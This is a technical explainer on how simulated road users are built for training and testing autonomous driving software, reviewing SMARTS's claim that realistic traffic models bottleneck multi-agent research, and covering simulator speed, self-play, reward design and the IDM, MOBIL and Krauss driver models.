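# Realistic and diverse simulated road users as a bottleneck for multi-agent research on autonomous driving

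## How driving software is trained and tested among simulated road users

Driving software decides how an autonomous vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes. Developers train and test much of it in simulators, because mistakes on real roads cost money and can kill people. In a simulator, programs have to control the other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. The 2020 paper introducing SMARTS, a simulator for research on many vehicles learning at once, argued that a shortage of good programs for controlling these road users was holding such research back.

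The *ego vehicle* is the vehicle controlled by the driving software being trained or tested. Any other car, cyclist or pedestrian in the simulation is a *simulated road user*, and those that are vehicles are also called *social vehicles*. A *behaviour model* is the program that decides how a simulated road user moves. Ransiek, Reis and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial and Reactive Traffic Entities for Behavior-Realistic Driving Simulation*, write it as a function, $a_t = f(o_t)$. At time $t$ the model takes an observation $o_t$, such as the positions of nearby vehicles and a map, and returns an action $a_t$, such as an acceleration and a steering command. A *policy* is a function of the same form, usually a neural network. Researchers use the word both for the software that drives the ego vehicle and for behaviour models trained by machine learning.

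### One simulation, step by step

Waymax (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023), a simulator from the self-driving car company Waymo, follows a typical routine. Each simulation starts from nine seconds of recorded city traffic. The recording includes a map of lanes and road edges and, for every tenth of a second, the colours of the traffic lights and each road user's position, heading, speed and size. The first second provides each road user's history, and the remaining eight seconds are simulated in 80 steps of 0.1 seconds each.

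At every step, the simulator gives the ego vehicle's policy an observation, with the positions of the other road users converted into coordinates centred on the ego vehicle, and the policy returns an action. The behaviour models choose actions for the other road users in the same way. The simulator then applies all the actions together and moves everything forward by a tenth of a second. It records a collision if the outlines of two road users overlap when viewed from above, checks whether the ego vehicle has left the road, and measures how far it has travelled along its route.

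Episode length and time step vary between projects. *Comfort by Construction* (2026) uses 9.1-second episodes with 0.1-second steps, while *DriveZero* (2026) trains in 22-second runs with 0.2-second steps. Both are short, but long enough for a merge or a turn.

### A left turn across oncoming traffic

Where traffic keeps to the right, an unprotected left turn is one in which the ego vehicle has a green light but must cross oncoming traffic that also has a green light. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) divides driving into 21 behaviours and assigns this one the heaviest safety load, because the software has to judge a gap in the oncoming traffic, avoid pedestrians on the crossing and keep the vehicle stable through the curve, all in one manoeuvre.

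In a hypothetical but ordinary turn across traffic, the ego vehicle needs four seconds to clear the oncoming lane. An oncoming car is 45 metres from the point where their paths cross and travels at 45 km/h. If its driver keeps that speed, the car gets there after 3.6 seconds, while the ego vehicle is still in the way. If its driver brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, the car is still 11 metres short when the lane clears. The ego vehicle does the same thing in both cases, so only the oncoming car's behaviour model determines whether the simulator records a safe turn or a crash.

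Traffic researchers often treat an unprotected left turn as a game with two players. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) summarises the usual moves as turning or waiting for the turning driver, and driving on or slowing down for the oncoming driver. The drivers risk a crash if one turns while the other drives on, and they waste time if one waits while the other slows down. If both keep hesitating, neither moves.

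Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, ran this scene in nuPlan, a dataset and closed-loop benchmark for driving policies built from recorded city driving. They tested five planners in 20 runs each, varying how cooperative the other drivers were. A planner that predicted the other cars' paths without regard to its own plan crashed in 5% of runs and deadlocked in 15%. Their own planner, which predicted how the other drivers would respond to each manoeuvre it was considering, never crashed and deadlocked in 5%. With 20 runs, 5% is a single run, so the results are weak evidence for ranking the planners. But the worst planner crashed twice and deadlocked six times, which shows that the same software can drive too aggressively or too cautiously in the same scene, depending on the other drivers.

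Simulated road users can make mistakes when turning left. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) describes a simulation of a large junction run by SMART, a learned behaviour model that had achieved the top realism score on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC), the main public benchmark for the realism of simulated road users. When the cars waiting on two opposite sides set off, those turning left failed to give way to those going straight, and several collided within two seconds. Driving software being tested at that junction would have had to cope with a pile-up caused by the behaviour model, though this single scene is little evidence of how often such collisions happen.

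### Positions or pictures

Some simulators render what a camera on the ego vehicle would record. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) describes one of these, CARLA, at length. CARLA uses a game engine to draw a three-dimensional city with weather and daylight, and it can also imitate lidar and radar. Driving software there has to work out from the images where the other cars are. Other simulators, such as Waymax, track only positions, speeds and outlines on a map, and are much faster. *GPUDrive* (2024), which draws no camera images in training, runs more than a million steps per second.

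Speed matters because learning by trial and error can take billions of steps, but a fast simulator that tracks positions can give a policy information that no sensor would provide, such as the exact speed of a motorcycle hidden behind a bus. Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) call such information privileged in *Pictura*. In the left-turn scene, a policy with privileged input would wait for the hidden motorcycle, and a camera-based policy trained to copy it would be learning to wait for something it cannot see.

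Two recent simulators take a middle approach, drawing the scene from the ego vehicle's viewpoint but as plain boxes and lines. The simulator in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) runs at about 50,000 steps per second on one graphics processor, where a step is one vehicle moving once. Yin and colleagues' simulator reaches up to 500,000 on a newer processor.

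Simulated road users can look realistic without behaving realistically. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, found that widely used tools, including CARLA, still rely mostly on hand-written rules or replayed recordings to control the surrounding traffic.

### Open loop and closed loop

In an *open-loop* test, the software receives a recorded situation and proposes what to do next, but its proposal does not affect what follows. The tester typically scores the proposal by its average distance from the path the human driver took. In *closed-loop* simulation, each action changes the situation the software faces next.

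Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeat, but for the left turn they can score the software too low or too high. If the recorded driver waited for one more car and the software proposes to go before it, the score drops even if the gap was safe. If the software creeps forward a little too far at each step, the score barely drops, because each step starts again from the recorded position. In closed loop, the errors add up until the front of the car is in the oncoming lane. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists accumulating errors, recovery from mistakes and interaction with other road users among the things open-loop evaluation cannot measure. Open-loop and closed-loop results can also disagree because closed-loop results depend on the steering controller and the simulated physics, according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026).

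A driving system can get a good open-loop score without any information about its surroundings. Rahmani and colleagues describe two studies in which simple networks that received only the ego vehicle's motion scored nearly as well as elaborate systems on the nuScenes dataset. Most of that dataset is straight driving, where holding the current speed is nearly always right.

Better open-loop metrics do give some indication of closed-loop performance. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares eight driving systems on NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark whose score also covers safety and progress, and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop one. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement, although some systems swapped places. NAVSIM's collision measure alone had a correlation of only 0.45. With more than eight systems, these figures could change, and the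 one for collisions could change considerably.

In a "closed-loop" simulation, other road users may or may not respond to the ego vehicle. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the ego vehicle moves freely and receives new simulated images at every step, but all other road users follow their recorded paths regardless of what it does.

### Where the behaviour comes from

Behaviour models draw on four main sources, and many simulators let the user mix them within one scene.

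*Log replay* moves simulated road users along their recorded paths, whatever the ego vehicle does. The motion is human, but in the left-turn scene, if the ego vehicle sets off earlier than the recorded driver did, the oncoming car will drive straight through it.

Hand-written rules compute each road user's actions from a formula. For example, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) sets a vehicle's acceleration from the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead. Road users controlled this way respond to the ego vehicle, but Ransiek and colleagues consider them too accommodating because they often stop to avoid a collision.

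*Imitation learning* trains a policy to reproduce recorded human driving by pairing each recorded situation with what the human did in it. The policy can learn habits that nobody thought to write down, but it may behave oddly once the simulation drifts into situations the recordings hardly cover.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to drive by trial and error, using rewards. It does not need recordings of human driving, so the policy will not necessarily drive like a human unless its designers build that in.

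### Reinforcement learning, alone and in company

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy to maximise the expected value of its total reward over time, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Fu and colleagues trained their driving agent with a very simple reward, a penalty at every step in which the vehicle was in a collision or off the road. Most designers also reward progress, because a car that never leaves its parking space can score well under penalties alone. Yin and colleagues reward reaching waypoints and goals, and penalise running a red light as well as crashing.

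In *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, several agents learn at once in a shared environment, each with its own reward. This is harder than training a single agent because the reward for an action depends on what the other agents do, and their behavior changes as they learn. For example, if oncoming drivers learn to brake for turning cars, turning into small gaps earns more reward. Once many cars do this, the oncoming drivers face a different problem from the one they learned to solve.

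In *self-play*, a policy trains in traffic controlled by copies of itself. For example, one network drives both a turning car and the oncoming car, and learns from the experience of both. Rowe and colleagues contrast this with the usual arrangement, in which a single learner drives among traffic that is replayed from recordings or controlled by hand-written rules. Under self-play, the surrounding traffic changes as the policy improves, and every vehicle yields training data. The longest run by Yin and colleagues, in which one policy controlled vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, covered about 35 million kilometres.

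### Partners in training, conditions in a test

Simulated road users are used in both training and testing, and a behaviour model that suits one may not suit the other. During training, the policy learns partly from how they react, so it can come to depend on their habits. During a test, the policy no longer changes. Testers want repeatable traffic so that they can compare two versions of the software, but they also want the traffic to have enough freedom to produce a range of situations. Ransiek and colleagues describe a common compromise, in which one or a few road users make their own decisions and the rest follow replayed trajectories.

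In *DriveZero*, a current example of training, the planner learned from 922,703 recorded nuPlan scenes, with replayed traffic in half of the training mix and IDM traffic in the other half. In a small experiment, Fu and colleagues trained one policy among replayed cars and another among IDM cars, then tested each in both kinds of traffic. The policy trained among IDM cars crashed nearly four times as often in replayed traffic as in IDM traffic.

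Developers often use the same model of road-user behaviour to train driving software and to test it. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), planners built with reinforcement learning often train against the same Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) traffic in which their developers later evaluate them. If the oncoming cars in that traffic always brake, a policy can learn to turn left into any gap, and the test will not reveal the flaw.

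## The claim that simulated road users hold back multi-agent research

By 2020, programs that learned by playing against each other had reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II, but researchers had rarely applied such methods to autonomous driving. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *SMARTS*, blamed the simulators. Their argument runs:

1. Driving on shared roads is a multi-agent problem, and multi-agent learning is a key part of the solution.
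2. To learn to interact, a policy needs simulated traffic that is both realistic and diverse.
3. The simulators available in 2020 offered only a small number of behaviour models.
4. Research on autonomous driving therefore stayed mostly with hand-written rules, with a few attempts at letting vehicles learn.

Zhou and colleagues argued that interaction was the unsolved part of driving, noting that autonomous cars already on the road tended to slow down and wait whenever a scene became complicated. Of the crashes involving autonomous cars in California in 2018, 57% were rear-end collisions and 29% were sideswipes, and in all of these collisions another car hit the autonomous one. They attributed these crashes to the autonomous cars' caution. The figures are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it, since a driver can also hit the car ahead by following too closely.

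Their evidence that simulators made the difference is a comparison with traffic management. Researchers in that field, who work on problems such as coordinating traffic lights, used the more advanced forms of multi-agent learning more often and had had good simulators for about twenty years. But the simulators may not be the whole reason, because a single authority usually runs all the traffic lights in a city, which makes coordinated learning a more natural fit.

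### The double merge and the six levels

Zhou and colleagues use the *double merge* to illustrate the problem. Two roads join, run side by side for a short stretch and then split again. Drivers who enter on the left and want to leave on the right have to weave through drivers doing the opposite. A driver who finds no gap must take the wrong exit or stop before the split and wait. Whether a gap opens depends on what the other drivers do, which depends partly on what this driver does.

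They use the scene to define six "multi-agent learning levels":

- **M0:** The car follows fixed rules. If an engineer has told it to change lanes only into gaps of 20 metres, it will still do so after a thousand merges.
- **M1:** The car learns from experience, without coordinating with other learners. It can come to anticipate how others react when it starts to move over, but what it has learned may fail when their behaviour changes.
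- **M2:** The car also models the other drivers, for example by estimating from the last few seconds of driving how likely one of them is to yield.
- **M3:** The cars exchange information during training, then drive independently. Each has learned what to expect of the others.
- **M4:** The cars at one place learn as a group towards an equilibrium, such as a Nash equilibrium, in which no driver would gain by changing strategy alone. The two streams weave through each other without much trouble.
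- **M5:** The cars consider effects beyond the scene. A car might hold back because forcing its way over now would cause a jam on the motorway behind it.

The levels rank ways of learning by how much coordination they involve, and a higher level does not guarantee better driving. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments on a double merge with background traffic, cars that each learned independently, using a standard algorithm called PPO, had a collision rate of 2% and completed 98% of their missions. Cars trained with MADDPG, which gives each learner extra information about the others during training and so resembles M3, had a collision rate of 17% and completed 80%. At an intersection without traffic lights, PPO had the higher collision rate, at 50% compared with 30% for MADDPG. Each figure is an average over only ten episodes, so the experiments do not settle whether coordinated learning helps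 in the double merge, the scene that was meant to call for it.

There is also a practical argument for M1 and M2. Rahmani and colleagues point out that a real autonomous vehicle cannot see other drivers' goals or intentions and has to infer them from how they move, and that a policy trained as a single agent learns under the same restriction. The fact that driving is a multi-agent problem does not imply that every good driving policy has to come from multi-agent learning.

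### The Social Agent Zoo

Researchers need good simulated road users to train policies that interact well, but a good simulated road user is itself a policy that interacts well. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2021) call this a "chicken-and-egg circularity" in the published version of their paper.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy was to start with whatever road users existed and improve them in rounds. SMARTS has a library of behaviour models called the *Social Agent Zoo*, which could start with hand-written scripts or models based on recorded driving. Researchers would train new policies among these, by self-play or by training a whole population of policies together, and add the results to the zoo. Outside researchers could contribute models too. The next policies would then train in more varied and more skilful traffic. Such a population might drift away from human driving, so Zhou and colleagues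 required at least some members to come from real driving data or expert knowledge.

Sophisticated behaviour models need a lot of computation, and a simulated city contains thousands of cars. SMARTS therefore uses these models only inside *bubbles*, regions that the researcher places where interaction matters, such as around a double merge. Outside the bubbles, the open-source traffic simulator SUMO moves cars as plain rectangles, which takes little computation. When a car reaches the edge of a bubble, SMARTS gives it a physical vehicle model and sensors and starts a zoo agent to control it, possibly on another machine. One computer can run a whole city's background traffic while others run the bubbles.

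All the background traffic in the paper's experiments came from SUMO. The experiments therefore tested learning algorithms in ordinary simulated traffic, not the bootstrapping loop, and left open whether a growing zoo would produce better drivers.

### What became of the zoo

SMARTS won the best system paper award at the 2020 Conference on Robot Learning, according to the organisers of a later contest in *NeurIPS 2022 Competition* (2022). Rasouli, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023) report in *Driving SMARTS Competition at NeurIPS 2022* that this contest drew 53 teams and 18 valid entries. The organisers tested the entries in 128 scenarios. Log replay controlled the surrounding cars in 57 of these, and a tool built into SMARTS controlled them in the rest.

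Every entry failed about half of the replay scenarios, most often through rear-end collisions. Rasouli and colleagues blame the entrants' cautious designs. A replayed car that cannot brake for a cautious car ahead would also make such crashes more likely.

Some merging tasks required an entry to control up to three cars at once, and the organisers had hoped to see explicit cooperation. Instead, the entries planned for each car separately and treated the others as ordinary traffic. By then researchers had a multi-agent simulator, a benchmark and a reason to make the cars cooperate, yet they chose single-agent methods. Missing tools were not the only thing holding them back, although the contest also lacked the realistic, reactive traffic that Zhou and colleagues had called for.

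The zoo stayed small. SMARTS's *Agent Zoo* documentation lists three trained agents, all contributed through the 2022 contest. According to the documentation of Huawei's *zoo package*, the code also includes simple agents that keep their lane, follow waypoints or replay a recording. The contest was a poor source of realistic road users because it ranked entries first by how many scenarios they completed and only third by how closely they resembled human driving. Rasouli and colleagues found that the two top-ranked entries often drove illegally or unnaturally, with sudden changes of heading and speed.

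Later work on SMARTS moved further from the original aim. In a 2023 SMARTS benchmark where cars follow a leader in single file, a policy that controls one car is copied into every car. The SMARTS web page for a second contest has "TODO" where the tracks, timeline and prizes should be. The developers also removed PyMARL, one of the three libraries of learning algorithms that SMARTS originally integrated, according to the changelog reproduced by the package-security service Safety CLI. The code remains public in Huawei's *SMARTS* repository, but the zoo never became the growing population its designers planned.

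Other groups supplied road users instead. The 2024 paper *GPUDrive* compared 19 driving simulators and found that 13 came with driver models. It did not count SMARTS among the 13, despite that simulator's agent zoo. Most of these simulators offered hand-written drivers, recordings or both. GPUDrive added drivers trained by reinforcement learning. They reached their goals 95% of the time on 1,000 training scenes, but the paper describes them as extremely aggressive and suggests using them as a stress test. Rahmani and colleagues found that rules and replay still dominated popular tools in 2026. The complaint about a small choice of behaviour models therefore remains fair for those tools, but researchers willing to look further now have much more to choose from.

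### Whether learning to interact needs realistic traffic

The strongest recent evidence against this claim comes from *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small neural network entirely among replayed cars. On nuPlan's reactive benchmark, where IDM controls the surrounding cars, the network scored 86.51 out of 100. That is 3.2 points more than the previous best planner trained by imitation, though the comparison left out planners that rely on hand-written rules or rule-based rewards. The same network scored only 32.36 when trained with plain imitation.

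So a policy can do well in reactive traffic without having trained in it. But IDM traffic is accommodating, so a policy that has never had to negotiate may still get through it. The result is weak evidence of how the policy would handle a double merge among drivers who might refuse to yield.

Other experiments show some benefit from better traffic. *MAPLE* (2026) compares training with different numbers of road users that react to the ego vehicle. With eight, the driving score on Bench2Drive was 2.6 points higher than with none and the success rate was 4.8 points higher, a modest gain. In *Investigation of different social agents in reinforcement learning for autonomous driving training* (2023), Tian used SMARTS to train policies in three kinds of traffic: SUMO's, the zoo's and that of DRIVE, a behaviour model from the company Inverted AI. Over six kinds of task on five maps, the policies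 trained among DRIVE cars were the most consistent at completing tasks, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Tian credits DRIVE's more diverse and interactive behaviour, but DRIVE differs from the others in several ways, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of diversity from that of realism.

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) trained a driving policy by self-play, without any recordings of human driving. It added hand-written road users and varied the vehicles' sizes, dynamics and rewards from episode to episode. This made the training traffic very diverse, but nobody had fitted it to human behaviour. The policy came top on a standard nuPlan test set and on InterPlan, a set of rare and highly interactive situations. Diversity therefore looks more important than realism for doing well on these benchmarks, whose own traffic is also simulated. Benchmark scores cannot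 show whether the same is true among human drivers.

### Simulator speed as the bottleneck

The 2024 GPUDrive paper gave a different explanation for why multi-agent learning had mastered games but had little influence on real driving software. It argued that existing simulators were too slow to supply the billions of steps that such learning needs.

Wu and colleagues compiled the speeds of several simulators that don't render camera images, counting each move by one road user as one *agent-step*. They include PufferDrive, a fast simulator built on Waymo's recorded scenes, and Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system.

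| Simulator | Agent-steps per second | Hardware | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nocturne | 2,000 | one consumer machine | its developers |
| GPUDrive | 22,000 | one server graphics processor | Wu and colleagues |
| Waymax | 319,000 | one server graphics processor | its developers |
| PufferDrive | 745,000 | one server graphics processor | Wu and colleagues |
| TerraZero | 1,300,000 | one server graphics processor | Wu and colleagues |
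| Gigaflow | 530,000 | eight server graphics processors | its developers |
| TerraZero | 2,800,000 | eight server graphics processors | Wu and colleagues |

Ten billion steps take 58 days at 2,000 agent-steps per second and a little over two hours at 1.3 million. These speeds are not strictly comparable, because simulator developers measured them under different conditions. GPUDrive is the clearest case. Its developers report more than a million steps per second, but Wu and colleagues measured 22,000 in a more realistic configuration. Even so, the range is far too wide for measurement differences alone to explain.

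Wu and colleagues call SMARTS orders of magnitude too slow for training a policy from scratch at scale because its main loop runs in Python on a CPU, though they do not give its speed. Bubbles let SMARTS spread a large simulation over many machines, but each step still took a lot of computation. If speed was the real bottleneck, improving the simulated road users in the SMARTS zoo could not have removed it.

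The case for speed is strong because large-scale self-play in driving took off once fast simulators existed, without anyone first building a collection of realistic road users. But a fast engine does not guarantee fast training. GPUDrive's training programs process 30 million steps per hour, or about 8,300 per second, less than 1% of the simulator's headline speed. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) argues that the behaviour model often limits simulation speed more than the engine does. A typical model processes every nearby piece of the map again for every road user at every step. With 50 road users and 80 steps, it can process the same crossing 4,000 times. Konstantinidis and colleagues process each piece once and reuse the result.

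The explanations based on speed and on road users therefore partly overlap. Better behaviour models tend to need more computation, so researchers who want realistic traffic get fewer training steps. Bubbles were meant to solve this problem.

### Learning among other learners

Another possible bottleneck is the instability of multi-agent learning, which a zoo of pretrained agents can partly address. The zoo's agents can stay fixed while one policy trains, so its learning problem does not change. However, the policy may learn to exploit the particular behavior of those agents.

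Self-play has the opposite problem. Copies of one policy might learn to handle the double merge by having the car on the right always give way. They would merge perfectly with each other but could fail when the car on the right has a human driver who doesn't know this convention. Wu and colleagues describe the general risk as policy drift. Other groups have tried to limit it by rewarding self-play policies for staying close to recorded driving or to a reference model of human behaviour.

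The GPUDrive developers trace this difficulty to a difference between driving and games. In a game like chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a policy that plays well against itself is making progress toward playing well against others. In traffic, many conventions work if everyone follows them, so a policy has to find the one people use, which is hard without data about people. This obstacle is close to the one Zhou and colleagues described, and realistic road users could remove it, though a faster simulator will not.

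### Rewards

Reinforcement learning can go wrong because of a badly chosen reward even when the simulated traffic is perfect. As Konstantinidis and colleagues note, nobody knows the reward human drivers maximise, so designers tune one by hand or derive it from recordings.

Canevaro and colleagues took the second route. At each step, their policy earns

$$r_t = \alpha_3 \exp\!\left(-\alpha_1 \frac{\delta_t}{\kappa_t + \epsilon}\right) + (1-\alpha_3)\exp\!\left(-\alpha_2 \,|v_t - v_t^{*}|\right)$$

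Here $\delta_t$ is the distance between the ego vehicle and the recorded driver's position at that moment, and $\kappa_t$ is how far the recorded driver moved during the step, so the same error lowers the reward less at higher speeds. The speeds of the ego vehicle and the recorded driver are $v_t$ and $v_t^{*}$, the constants $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ set the strictness and balance of the two terms, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The reward is close to 1 when the policy drives as the human did and falls towards 0 as its driving becomes less similar.

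This reward requires replayed traffic. If the other cars reacted to the ego vehicle, the scene would diverge from the recording, and the recorded path would no longer show what a human would have done. Canevaro and colleagues therefore chose unreactive road users for the sake of a good reward, the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues recommended.

Konstantinidis and colleagues learn the reward instead. They train a second network, the *discriminator*, to estimate the probability $D$ that a piece of driving is real, and they reward the policy with $\log D - \log(1-D)$. If $D$ stays at 0.1 for simulated driving, the reward is about −2.2 at every step. Since a crash ends the episode, the policy can reduce its total penalty by crashing early. They prevent this by adding an offset that keeps the average reward at a chosen level. The problem arises whatever the surrounding traffic is like, so better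 road users alone would not have been enough.

### Research beyond a single learner

The last step of the 2020 argument, that research still relies mostly on rules and single learners, is out of date. In Wu and colleagues' system, one shared policy controls cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians and learns from the experience of all of them, while each road user acts on its own observations. The system is closest to M3, and it produced one of the strongest fully learned planners of 2026. M4 and M5 are still much harder to reach, partly because it is unclear which equilibrium a driving policy should aim for, as the GPUDrive developers point out.

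Self-play also reduces the circularity that Zhou and colleagues described, since nobody has to supply good road users in advance. They had listed self-play among the sources for their zoo, but they expected real driving data to make the simulated traffic behave like people, which self-play alone does not guarantee.

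## Hand-written driver models and what they leave out

Most of the behaviour models available in 2020 were formulas, and engineers and physicists had written the best known ones to study traffic jams. Each formula covers one narrow decision, such as how hard to brake behind another car or when to change lane, and a simulator combines several to make a driver.

### Following the car ahead

Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, introduced the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) to describe cars in a single motorway lane. It computes a car's acceleration from its speed $v$, the bumper-to-bumper gap $s$ to the car ahead, and the closing speed $\Delta v$, which is how much faster it is going than that car:

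$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right],\qquad s^* = s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

The other symbols describe the driver: the desired speed $v_0$, the maximum acceleration $a$, the comfortable braking rate $b$, the time gap $T$ the driver likes to keep, and the distance $s_0$ between cars at a standstill.

The 1 in the brackets stands for full acceleration on an empty road. The term $(v/v_0)^4$ reduces the acceleration as the car speeds up, until it reaches zero at the desired speed $v_0$. The exponent of 4 is a compromise between 1, which would make the acceleration fade from the moment the car sets off, and a very large value, which would hold it constant right up to $v_0$. The last term makes the car brake. It is the square of the ratio between the desired gap $s^*$ and the actual gap, so halving the actual gap makes the term four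 times as large.

The desired gap is the sum of the standstill distance, the distance the car covers in its preferred time gap, and a part that grows with the closing speed. Treiber and colleagues show why the closing-speed part prevents crashes. A car heading for a stationary obstacle must brake at a steady rate of at least $b_k = v^2/(2s)$ to stop in time. Under the formula, it brakes at roughly $b_k^2/b$. If $b_k$ is below $b$, the car brakes more gently than $b_k$, so $b_k$ rises. If $b_k$ is above $b$, the car brakes harder than $b_k$, so $b_k$ falls. In both cases, the braking rate approaches $b$.

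Take a car travelling at $v = 15$ m/s whose driver would like to do $v_0 = 20$ m/s, with $T = 1.5$ s, $s_0 = 2$ m, $a = 1.5$ m/s² and $b = 2$ m/s². The car ahead is doing 10 m/s, so $\Delta v = 5$ m/s. The desired gap is 2 + 22.5 + 21.7, or about 46 m. If the actual gap is 30 m, the acceleration is

$$1.5\,[\,1 - 0.32 - 2.37\,] \approx -2.5\ \text{m/s}^2,$$

which is firm but ordinary braking. Nearly all of it comes from the closing speed. Behind a leader that was also doing 15 m/s, the car would want a gap of 24.5 m and would hardly change its speed.

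### When another car cuts in

The formula depends on only one other car, the leader in the same lane. Suppose the lane ahead is clear and a car in the next lane starts to move into it. A human driver would notice the indicator or the drift and ease off. IDM has no term for a car that is still mostly in the next lane, so it gives the acceleration for an empty road, 1.5 × (1 − 0.32), or about 1.0 m/s².

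Once the other car crosses the line, the simulator treats it as the leader, 10 m ahead and 5 m/s slower. The braking term jumps to $(46.2/10)^2 \approx 21$, and the formula gives a deceleration of about 31 m/s², which no passenger car can reach. SUMO, the traffic simulator that supplied the background cars for the SMARTS experiments, has a default emergency limit of 9 m/s² for a passenger car, according to its manual page *Car-Following-Models*. If the other car held its speed, steady braking at 1.25 m/s² would have avoided a collision.

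The inventors of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) recognized that it can overreact when another car cuts in. *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2009) describes a simulation in which a car merges 10 m in front of another when both are doing 80 km/h. The gap is short but isn't shrinking, and a human would probably lift off the accelerator and let it grow. The IDM car braked at 8 m/s², the simulation's limit for physically possible braking. The paper attributes this to IDM's assumption that the car ahead may make a full emergency stop at any time, whereas human drivers trust that it won't do so without a reason.

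They wanted a formula for adaptive cruise control in real cars, where such braking would be unacceptable, so they added a second estimate. It gives the acceleration $a_{\text{CAH}}$ that just avoids a crash if the car ahead goes on accelerating or braking as it is now. Where IDM's own value $a_{\text{IDM}}$ is lower by some amount $d$, the car uses a blend of the two:

$$0.99\left(a_{\text{CAH}} - b\tanh\frac{d}{b}\right) + 0.01\,a_{\text{IDM}}$$

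The subtracted term never exceeds $b$, however large $d$ becomes, which removes most of IDM's overreaction. The weight of 0.99 is a new parameter they call a coolness factor. In their test, braking now stayed within 2 m/s². In the 10 m example above, $a_{\text{CAH}}$ is −1.25 and the blend comes to about −3.5 m/s², which is hard braking but plausible. The fix does not change what happens before the other car crosses the line, when the car behind is still speeding up.

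In tests of driving software, this overreaction can look like courteous driving. If an ego vehicle forces its way into a 10 m gap among plain IDM cars, the car behind brakes as hard as the simulator allows, so the gap proves big enough.

### Changing lanes

IDM does not model lane changes, so it is usually paired with MOBIL ("Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane Changes"), which Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008) describe in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*. MOBIL uses a car-following formula such as IDM to calculate how each affected car would accelerate with and without the lane change, and then applies two tests.

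The safety test looks at the car that would end up behind. It must not have to brake harder than a limit of about 4 m/s². The incentive test compares gains and losses:

$$\tilde a_{\text{own}} - a_{\text{own}} \;>\; p\left[(a_{\text{new}}-\tilde a_{\text{new}}) + (a_{\text{old}}-\tilde a_{\text{old}})\right] + a_{\text{th}}$$

Here $a$ is a car's acceleration without the lane change, and $\tilde a$ is its acceleration after the lane change. The subscripts stand for the car that may change lanes, the car that would be behind it in the new lane and the car behind it in the old one. The threshold $a_{\text{th}}$, typically 0.2 m/s², prevents lane changes for a trivial gain. The *politeness factor* $p$ is the weight the driver gives to the effect on the other two cars, from 0 for an egoist to 1 for someone who weighs it as heavily as the effect on their own car.

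In the earlier example, a car is braking at 2.5 m/s² behind a slower one, with nobody behind it. The next lane is clear ahead, so the car could accelerate at 1.0 m/s² there, a gain of 3.5. Another car with the same parameters is 22 m back in that lane, travelling at 17 m/s. If the first car moved over, the second would have to brake at 3.6 instead of accelerating at 0.7, a loss of 4.3. A driver with $p = 0$ or $p = 0.5$ moves over, and one with $p = 1$ stays put. If the second car were only 20 m back, it would have to brake at 4.5, and the safety test would keep every driver in lane, whatever their $p$.

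The politeness factor allows a little interaction, since according to *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* it lets a "pushy" driver coming up from behind induce a slower one to move aside. But a MOBIL driver never creeps towards the line to find out whether somebody will make room. With the parameters used here and both cars at 15 m/s, the safety test rules out any gap of less than about 13 m to the car behind, so in a dense double merge the car can only wait for a longer gap. If a developer raises the braking limit, the car will move into shorter gaps, but still without first testing whether the driver behind will make room.

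### SUMO's default driver

SUMO's own default is a different car-following model, which Stefan Krauß developed in the 1990s. Erdmann and Wagner (2025), in *SUMO's Interpretation of the Krauß Model*, explain the idea as something close to what people learn in driving school. A following car should be able to stop without hitting the car ahead, even if that car brakes to a halt:

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} + v\tau \;\le\; \frac{V^2}{2B} + g$$

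On the left is the follower's braking distance plus the distance it covers during its time headway $\tau$. On the right are the leader's braking distance, from its speed $V$ at braking rate $B$, and the gap $g$. With $B = b$, solving for $v$ gives the highest safe speed:

$$v_{\text{safe}} = -b\tau + \sqrt{(b\tau)^2 + V^2 + 2bg}$$

At each step the car takes the lowest of three speeds: the one it could accelerate to, the safe speed and its maximum. SUMO then subtracts a small random amount to represent imperfect driving.

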